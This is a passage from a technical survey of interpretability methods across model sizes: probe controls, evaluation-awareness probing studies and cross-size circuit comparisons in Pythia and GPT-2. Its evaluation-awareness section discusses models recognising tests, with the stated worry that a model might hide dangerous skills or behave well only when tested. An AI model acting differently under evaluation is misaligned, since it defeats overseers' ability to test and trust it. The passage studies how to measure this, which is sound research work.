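The most direct check on the probing recipe is a positive control. The ball's location can serve as one if both models can answer questions about it. Suppose the location probe scores 0.90 on the large model and 0.85 on the small one, while the false-belief probe scores 0.95 and 0.52. Width, depth and the number of examples would then be poor explanations for the false-belief gap. If the location probe instead scored 0.60 on the small model, they could explain much of that gap.

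Sentiment would be too easy a property for comparing probes, since probes can detect it even in a BERT with random weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an AUROC of 0.98 for sentiment in LLaMA.

Li and Kim's study shows that when a model is known to have an ability, a probe's failure to detect it can reveal a weak probing method. All 25 of their models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to matched ungrammatical ones more often than chance. The researchers then fitted mass-mean probes on 1,600 sentences and tested them on 67 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of such pairs. A probe passed on a dataset only if it beat versions trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Probes passed on 94% of the datasets for Qwen3-14B and 13% for Pythia-14M.

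Part of this large difference comes from the probe rather than from the models' grammatical knowledge. When Li and Kim scored probes and probabilities both by how often they ranked the grammatical sentence higher, the probes did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. The probing method therefore underestimated the small models relative to their own outputs. It also required the probes to generalise from one collection of sentences to another, so a small model could fail because it represented different grammatical errors in different directions.

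A positive control shows only that the probing recipe can detect concepts about as easy to read as the control concept. The small model might represent the ball's location clearly and Anna's belief faintly, so that the location probe would succeed but the belief probe would miss a representation that exists. Testing several control concepts of increasing difficulty would show roughly how faint a representation can be in each model before the recipe fails to detect it.

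## Evaluation awareness compared across model sizes

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous skill or behave well only during tests. Researchers disagree about whether this ability grows with model size, partly because the usual probes may detect the format of tests rather than evaluation awareness.

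*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote about 200 yes-or-no questions asking the model whether it knew it was being evaluated. They ran each question with both answers and recorded the activations at the answer token. At each layer, they used the difference between the average activations for yes and for no as the direction of a mass-mean (or mean-difference) probe. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at each token onto that direction and averaged the results. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them tests and half ordinary requests.

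Layer 23, the best of the model's 80 layers, gave an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at that layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. The probe clearly beat these baselines, but neither length nor special characters would identify a multiple-choice question. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that it misclassified some users' requests that looked like benchmark maths problems. The two versions of each training question had the same format, so a difference in format can't have produced the direction. But the SAD prompts differ in format as well as purpose, and the direction can still respond to format even though it wasn't learned from it.

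### The power-law claim

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against size. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, which would let researchers forecast it in larger models.

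The evidence for a power law is thin. The paper gives neither an exponent nor a measure of fit, and the distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law couldn't continue indefinitely. The paper reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, which the main analysis excludes. Those ten include two sizes of Llama 3.1 and five of Gemma 3, but the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, departs from the trend.

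Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen2.5 models because the small ones scored unusually high and the scores didn't rise with size. They cited earlier reports that Qwen models' training data included benchmark data, but didn't check whether it included SAD. Excluding a family partly because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than the data support.

Measuring the distance from 0.5 also counts a probe as successful when it ranks prompts backwards. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found such a case in Phi-3 Medium. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.22 at three layers and never rose above 0.73, so by this measure the model's best layers are ones where the probe ranked the prompts backwards. Something in the activations at those layers separates the two kinds of prompt, but it is hard to call it the awareness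 that the probe was trained to detect. Searching over layers is a smaller problem, since it would favour an 80-layer model by only about 0.02.

A model's score can also depend on its chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default one gave a much higher score than the others. They took this as a reason to use each developer's own template. Some of the difference between model families could therefore come from their templates rather than their weights.

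### More sizes within a family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same training questions and the same 400 SAD prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, and chance on the direct question is 50%.

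| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
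| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

Evaluation awareness does not rise steadily with size in any family. In Qwen2.5 it rises, falls and then partly recovers, while in Gemma 2 it falls with size, both in the probe and in the model's answers. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024. Sampling noise could therefore explain the gap between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, but probably not the drop from 0.792 in the 3B to 0.690 in the 7B.

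Manek also tested whether the models had memorised SAD. Given the first 60% of a question, none of them completed it in words close to the original, and Qwen came no closer than the other families. All the models predicted the SAD prompts less well than similar text. These tests don't rule out that a model was trained on text about AI evaluations in general, but they weaken the reason for excluding Qwen.

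Manek's main finding is that the best layer shifts from late in small models to early in large ones. Manek cautiously suggests that small models piece together local cues while large ones represent the whole context from the start. There is a simpler explanation for at least one model, Qwen2.5 14B. It has 48 layers, and by Manek's definitions a depth of 0.021 is the input to the first, before any attention head has moved information between tokens. The probe's direction there can depend only on the embeddings of the answer letters, and a prompt's score only on which tokens it contains. The AUROC of 0.754 at that depth therefore reflects vocabulary, regardless of the model's size.

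The shift in depth is also absent from several other families. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used similar probes on a wider set of models. In the base versions of Gemma 3, the best layer moved later with size, from layer 16 of 25 in the 1B to layer 46 of 47 in the 12B. Qwen3 showed no clear pattern. For Gemma 2 9B, the paper reports the best layer near the start of the network, whereas Manek found it near the end. The two studies agree closely on Llama 3.2 1B, with scores of 0.860 and 0.873 at about the same depth.

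Unstable scores may explain some of this disagreement. In Singh and Chaudhary's results for Gemma 3 4B, the AUROCs at layers 12 to 15 are 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. Neighbouring layers usually give much more similar results, and Gemma 3's massive activations may be causing these jumps. When scores vary this much between layers, the location of the best layer is weak evidence of where the model represents anything.

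### Separating format from purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation with a two-by-two design that varied a prompt's source (evaluation or user) and its format (benchmark or free-form). The usual comparison covers only two of the four combinations, benchmark questions and users' free-form requests, so a probe can succeed by detecting either source or format.

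To fill the other two cells, Devbunova took opening lines from MuTual, a dataset that tests dialogue reasoning, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova then trained a standard probe on only the usual comparison and a "paired" probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was an evaluation. Both probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

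| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form lines from an evaluation dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' free-form requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the benchmark questions and the users' free-form requests for length. Formal language can't either, since the probe still classified nearly all of the users' requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure.

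The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because Devbunova trained and tested it on different prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise each source. All the free-form evaluation prompts came from MuTual, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the user requests in benchmark format. An isolated line of dialogue also gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so the probe, which scored 100% on such lines, seems more likely to have recognised MuTual's style than an evaluation. A stronger test would use prompts from sources that were not in the training data.

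The standard probe's failure doesn't necessarily apply to the scaling studies either, because Devbunova trained on benchmark questions and chat, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained on pairs that share a format. Nayan and colleagues tested the Nguyen-style probe on Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. The table shows the best AUROC for each version of Gemma 3 on SAD and on those format-controlled prompts.

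| Gemma 3 version | SAD | Format-controlled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 0.761 | 0.697 |
| 4B base | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| 12B base | 0.696 | 0.665 |
| 1B instruction-tuned | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| 4B instruction-tuned | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| 12B instruction-tuned | 0.810 | 0.728 |

The probe still does better than chance on the controlled prompts, so format doesn't account for its whole score. But the score rises steadily with model size only for instruction-tuned models on SAD, the combination Chaudhary and colleagues used.

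### The same confound in reasoning

Other probing studies have the same weakness when each category of prompt comes from its own dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is finding the best explanation for some evidence). They used 250 problems of each type, drawn from a different benchmark for each type. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time, and a probe trained to name the benchmark was too, because the two sets of labels were identical.

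They then used a regression to remove what the activations shared with the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explained all of the separation.

This test could only have come out this way, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning. Removing the benchmark therefore also removes the average difference between the types, whether or not the model represents them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal. Their result shows that the original 100% was uninformative, but it leaves open whether the model distinguishes types of reasoning. Devbunova's design avoids the problem by putting both labels into both formats, so removing format need not remove the concept.

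### What 37 models report and what they encode

In their behavioural test, Nayan and colleagues showed 37 open models 500 conversations and asked whether each conversation came from an evaluation. Models with up to 2 billion parameters performed near chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On average, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in model size.

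Instruction tuning made a larger difference, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. At 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters, going from 0.5 to 32 billion would add about 0.13, which is less than instruction tuning added to Gemma 2 9B. A researcher can therefore attribute a gap between siblings to size only if their post-training matches. Part of the gain from instruction tuning may come from the models getting better at answering questions rather than at recognising tests.

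The models did worse on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on the conversations to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Gemma 3 1B Instruct scored highest, at 0.622, although models in its size range had been near chance on the conversations. A researcher who chose a negative control based on the conversation scores would have chosen one of the better performers on Devbunova's prompts.

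Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using some of the SAD prompts, and tested it on altered versions of others. The alterations reduced the model's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.983 and 0.991. They take this as evidence that models keep an internal representation of evaluation even when their answers are wrong, but all of these figures come from one model.

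The alterations added the same text before or after every prompt, such as a statement that the AI was undergoing testing, so the probe could still use any difference in topic or wording between SAD's tests and its ordinary requests. A mean-difference probe that was not trained on SAD stayed near chance in the same experiment. The figure of 0.98 shows that the logistic regression still works when an instruction is added, but not that it detects evaluation independently of format. Nobody ran this probe on a small sibling.

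The mean-difference probes on models with up to 2 billion parameters scored between 0.66 and 0.86 on SAD at each model's best layer. The published results average 0.72 for these models and 0.73 for the larger ones. Luck in choosing a layer would explain only a few hundredths of the difference between these scores and 0.5. So small models encode something that separates SAD's tests from its ordinary requests about as clearly as large models do, even though they can't sort conversations into the same two categories.

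It is unclear whether the probe measures evaluation awareness. Across models, its score had almost no relationship to how well they classified the conversations (a rank correlation of −0.11). For one model, there is evidence that the probe's direction affects answers. Adding it at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reduced the model's AUROC on the conversations from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas adding a random direction gave 0.685. The steered model labeled most conversations as evaluations, including 83% of the real ones.

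### Base models as controls

If evaluation awareness came from post-training, the target's own base model should lack it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* using Olmo 3 7B and 32B. They trained a new probe on the base model and another after each stage of post-training. The texts in each training pair differed only in whether they described the user as real or as an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probes could separate users' requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

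The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed roughly stable. The directions found after fine-tuning and after later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was lower, at 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B. Reusing the finished model's probe on the base model could therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two.

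These results show that the base model isn't a clean negative control for the probe's signal. They don't rule out the format explanation, because MASK questions differ from users' requests in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched training pairs make a surface cue unlikely. The same defence applies to the original Llama probe, but in both cases it is incomplete because matching the training pairs leaves the test prompts unmatched.

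The models also rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each finished model's responses to MASK showed no sign of it, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted which responses would show one. A sibling's failure to mention being tested is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't encode the distinction.

### Cues that change with size

Singh and Chaudhary found signs that small and large models rely on different cues, so an artifact in one may be missing from the other. They asked six models to explain whether a prompt came from a test, and used a larger model to sort the explanations. Gemma 3 1B cited the format or artificial-looking details, such as placeholder names, in 96% of cases, compared with 94% for the 4B and 66% for the 12B. The share of explanations based on recognising a known benchmark rose from 1% for the 1B to 15% for the 12B, and the share based on working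 out the prompt's purpose rose from 0.5% to 17.5%.

These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones, and the instructions had asked for "structural or semantic evidence". A second method, tried only on the Phi-3 family, supported the same conclusion. It estimated how much each token contributed to the answer, and the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini but 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

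Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of size on these cues. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports an AUROC 0.13 higher for Anthropic's Opus than for its smaller sibling Haiku, but the models also differ in training and release date. Scores depend on the wording of the question too. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 gave scores of at most 0.05 when asked about their motivation and above 0.89 when asked about their origin.

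### What a small sibling could have revealed

When Manek asked Llama 3.2 1B directly, it recognised tests only at chance, yet its probe score was 0.873, higher than the 0.816 for Nguyen and colleagues' 70B model. A probe that scores higher on a model with no apparent ability to recognise tests may be detecting something simpler than recognition. Using the 1B model as a negative control would have given Nguyen and colleagues a useful warning of this possibility.

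The result still wouldn't have proved that the probe was wrong. Only 60% of the 1B model's answers were in a usable form, so it may have failed at the task for other reasons, and it could have inherited a representation from the larger Llama models that Meta used to make it. If the control had been the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose best AUROC in Nayan and colleagues' results was 0.595, the gap to 0.816 would instead have looked like evidence that evaluation awareness emerges with scale.

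A low score on a small sibling can't rule out artifacts that grow with model size. Suppose a probe responds only to benchmark questions that a model has memorised. The 70B model has memorised many of them and the 1B model almost none, so the probe scores 0.80 on the 70B and 0.52 on the 1B. The 1B looks like a clean negative control, even though the probe detects memorised questions, not awareness of being tested. The same could happen with format if the larger model represents the layout of a multiple-choice question more clearly.

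Researchers can test for such an artifact in the target model itself by changing the prompts. Putting users' requests into benchmark format requires no assumption about what a smaller model knows, and it revealed the standard probe's error in a single 8-billion-parameter model. Benchmark questions written after the model was trained would test for memorisation in the same way.

Comparing a model with its sibling can be informative about scale once both have gone through those controls. The researcher would train a paired probe on each model, using several sources for every combination of format and purpose, and test it on sources that neither probe had seen. If the probe worked on the 70B and failed on the 1B, a shared difference in format could not explain the gap. The 1B would still need to pass a positive control on the same prompts, such as distinguishing requests for advice from requests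 for facts across both formats.

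## Comparing circuits across model sizes

Researchers can't say that a smaller sibling lacks a circuit until they decide what counts as having it. A list of components, such as "heads 1 and 2 in layer 4", doesn't identify the circuit in another model. As Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have no reason to expect head 2 to do the same job in two models, even if the models differ only in their random seed.

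### Five ways for circuits to match

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because every brain is different. They match cells between animals by properties such as gene expression, connections and the timing of their activity. Trott borrows the idea and proposes five criteria for matching circuits:

- Functional. The components do the same job, so that removing them changes each model's behaviour in the same way.
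- Developmental. They appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional. They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational. They connect to other components in the same way.
- Configurational. Their weights occupy a similar region or form a similar geometric structure.

Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, meet at least four of the five criteria. If "Mary Smith" occurs in a text and "Mary" appears again, an induction head attends to "Smith" and raises the probability that "Smith" comes next. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads form at similar times in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition they depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Trott knows of no study that has tested the configurational criterion on them.

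The criteria can give different results. The previous-token heads in Trott's own experiment developed on nearly the same schedule in every model, but their positions varied considerably between seeds and even more between sizes. A researcher who looked only at the matching depth could have reported a head as missing when it was a few layers away.

Trott treats function as the minimum standard, and function is also the criterion that matters for a negative control. If the sibling performs the same function with different heads in different layers, it still has the mechanism, so a method that detects the mechanism there has not produced a false positive.

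### One algorithm in several Pythia models

The most detailed comparison of circuits across sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion. They used four tasks:

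- completing sentences like the "Mary and John" example (70 sentences)
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name (70 sentences)
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (200 sentences)
- choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" (200 sentences)

To find a circuit, they scored each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted input instead. For the store sentence, the corrupted input has Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. They ranked the edges by score and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other edges carried corrupted values. This test of faithfulness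 is demanding because the circuits often contained less than 5% of the edges.

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on each task. The attention heads responsible for that performance also formed at similar points in training. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the remaining name formed between 2 and 8 billion.

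Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the models used the same algorithm for the name task. Pythia-160M goes through the same three steps as GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to producing the answer. At each step, the researchers ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the step. The ratio was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. The ratios stayed fairly steady over training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

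The heads that implemented the algorithm were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost that function just as a head six layers later gained it. Performance hardly changed in either case. Comparing circuits by head number would have found different circuits at two checkpoints of the same model.

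The models also differed. Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Heads that lower the score of a repeated word helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, but in GPT-2 small they lowered the right name's score.

Larger models generally had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. If each correlation covers six models, only the 0.9 for years is statistically significant on its own. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a larger model spreads the same role over more heads.

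For the name task, Pythia-160M can serve as a replication of the Pythia-2.8B result but not as a negative control. Finding the circuit in both shows that the method works on both and that the mechanism doesn't need 2.8 billion parameters. Among the models examined for circuits, the only candidate for a negative control is Pythia-70M, which never learned the task. It might still contain some of the circuit's parts, since induction heads are useful for much more than names.

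This consistency may not extend to harder tasks. Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models could learn, and acknowledge that more complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Researchers usually want a negative control for abilities that small models seem to lack, and this study didn't cover such abilities.

### Earlier work on GPT-2 Medium and Chinchilla

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) were the first to test whether the name circuit in the 12-layer GPT-2 small carries over to a larger sibling, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They repeated the original patching procedure on 1,000 sentences and found that GPT-2 Medium has every type of head in the smaller model's circuit.

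In GPT-2 small, the heads that lower the correct name's score may be a hedge against confident mistakes. In GPT-2 Medium, a similar head, the most important in the circuit, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score instead, which helps the model choose the correct name. Whether the two models have the same head depends on whether heads are matched by mechanism or by effect on the task, since both models have a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but only the larger model's head lowers the score of the wrong answer.

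Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 Medium a second task, in which it had to name the colour of one object from a list of three coloured objects. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for at least one task, 25 (78%) ranked among the most important for both. The model answered correctly only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colours. The heads that steer attention away from wrong names were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours.

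When the researchers adjusted three of these heads and the score-lowering head to act as they do with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This shows that a model can perform poorly on a task while containing most of the necessary circuit. The model couldn't necessarily do the task already, because the researchers supplied a signal that it had failed to produce. A sibling that fails a task may also contain most of the circuit for it.

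*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied similar methods to DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question once it knows the answer's text. Activation patching and related techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the letter. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "the third item", but position explained only part of what the heads did when random labels replaced the usual letters.

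That partial failure matters for comparing models because two siblings tested only on the usual letters might both have fitted the "third item" description while relying partly on something else. Researchers therefore need to test a functional match on inputs where the proposed function and its likely alternatives would give different answers.

### Different edges, same computation

A circuit search can also return different circuits when the computation hasn't changed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this "phantom specialization". They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, then had to predict the target.

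They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture of all four. They took three separate samples for each of these five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. The search method, ACDC, removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. On this evidence alone, the models seemed to process rare and common words somewhat differently.

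Bayat Makou and colleagues next tested whether the edges specific to one band had an effect specific to that band. They took the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The last column of the table gives the average gain on the other bands as a share of the gain on the edges' own band. The edge counts are calculated from the percentages.

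| Model | Edges in an average circuit | Share of the model's edges | Overlap within a band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 410 | 30.9% | 0.80 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 1,410 | 12.3% | 0.59 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 3,550 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 910 | 9.1% | 0.48 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,260 | 2.8% | 0.39 | 97% |

Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in three or more conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

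An intervention on the whole model gave a consistent result. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from another sentence and checked whether the model then gave the second sentence's answer. The same four models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two sentences came from the same band.

These tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten tiny transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of them, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same search then found circuits that overlapped by only 0.21 between rules, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

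Whole circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller replication on verb agreement supports this explanation. In it, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

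The study found that repeated circuit searches on Pythia-1.4B, with the same task and word-frequency band, overlapped by only 0.39. A researcher who runs one search on each of two models therefore can't tell a real difference from this chance variation. Because the study varied word frequency within each model, it doesn't show that differences between siblings are illusory.

The noise can also look like an effect of scale. In Pythia-70M, 73.7% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.2% did. The transfer results suggest that the larger model has more ways to compute the same answer, and that the search finds different ones each time. Without these results, a researcher might conclude that the larger model had developed separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

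The choice of faithfulness test can add another false difference between model sizes. A strict test preserves only the edges in the circuit, while a looser one preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. For the edges common to all conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. An incomplete circuit can therefore look much more faithful in the larger model.

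### Circuits that aren't specific to the task

Two siblings can also appear to share a circuit because the search has found components that the models need for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

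For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLPs) with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then set those components to zero and measured how much accuracy dropped on that task and on the other five.

For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. By the usual standard, these components mattered for the task. But with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

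Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the selected neurons varied so much between examples that the task's circuit typically included only about 4% of those selected for any one example.

The low specificity comes partly from using whole components as the units of a circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs, and over 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. A circuit of 20 components would include at least 18 of the 26 MLPs, and any two such circuits would share at least ten. Zeroing that many MLPs would damage almost any ability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

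Finding a faithful circuit of this kind in a small sibling would be only weak evidence that the sibling shares a particular mechanism with the target. The researcher can check by ablating the circuit in each model and testing an unrelated task, such as addition. If ablation impairs addition as much as it impairs the name task, the models may share only mechanisms that serve many tasks.

Li and Subramani also found that the scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Comparing a published circuit from a large model with a new one from its sibling is therefore unreliable unless the same method produced both.

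### Size limits and backup components

A rule that fixes the size of a circuit will favour one sibling over the other. If a researcher keeps the 500 most important edges in each model on the copying task, that would be more edges than the average circuit has in Pythia-70M, but less than a quarter of the average in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's circuit would probably fail the faithfulness test, and the researcher might conclude that the model had no compact mechanism.

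Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar problem when they repeated their analysis with EAP-IG. EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges as the ACDC circuits were right 24% of the time in Pythia-70M and 2% in Pythia-1.4B, although the full 1.4B model is much better at the task. To reach half of the full model's accuracy, the EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuits in Pythia-70M and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B.

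Keeping a fixed percentage of edges has the opposite bias. Five per cent of Pythia-70M's edges would be about 66, far fewer than the 410 in its average circuit. Five per cent of Pythia-1.4B's edges would be about 4,000, nearly twice as many as its circuit has.

It is fairer to fix the faithfulness and let circuit size vary, as Tigges and colleagues did with their 80% threshold. But this works only if the model can do the task. If a sibling prefers the right name by only 0.05 logits, a circuit needs to reproduce just 0.04 to pass. Tigges and colleagues therefore treat circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, as generally meaningless. A researcher should require a minimum effect in the full model before looking for a circuit.

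Backup components cause trouble when researchers measure a head's importance by ablating it. In GPT-2 small, other heads took over when Wang and colleagues ablated those that copy the name. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work from 2023 by McGrath and others that found the same thing more generally and called it the Hydra effect. The measured effect is then

drop in the score = what the head contributed − what the backups add after its removal

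Suppose a head contributes 3 logits in a large model, and backup heads add 2.5 when it is ablated. The measured drop is only 0.5. If the corresponding head in a small sibling contributes 2 logits and has no backup, the measured drop is 2. The head would look four times as important in the small model, although it contributes less there. A researcher using a cut-off of 1 logit would find the mechanism in the small model and miss it in the large one.

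To reveal the backups, a researcher can remove the head while holding all later components at their original values, which prevents them from compensating. Another method is to ablate the head, see which other heads increase their contribution, and ablate them all together.

Larger models may have more backups, which would explain why repeated searches on them return less similar circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their results consistent with this but not proof of it, because a search can return different edges for other reasons. Ablating several of the alternative circuits in one model would be a more direct test.

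### A worked comparison

A researcher has found a circuit in a 7-billion-parameter model that seems to track an object's location, and wants to know whether the 1-billion-parameter sibling has it too. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first defines the circuit's function without mentioning layers or heads. The circuit should carry the object's current location to the end of the text, where the model names it. A typical story is "Anna puts her ball in the basket. Ben moves it to the box. The ball is now in the". The corrupted version swaps the basket and the box. The score for "box" exceeds the score for "basket" by 4.0 logits in the 7B model and 1.5 in the 1B model. Both models can do the task, so it makes sense to look for a circuit in each.

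The researcher then searches each model separately, using the same method on five fresh samples of stories, and keeps the edges that appear in at least three of the five searches. The 7B circuit needs 1,900 edges to reproduce 3.3 of the model's 4.0 logits (83% faithfulness), and the 1B circuit needs 400 to reproduce 1.3 of 1.5 (87%). The strict test, which preserves only these edges, gives the same figures on new stories. Ablating either circuit ruins the model's answers about the ball but hardly affects its choice between "is" and "are".

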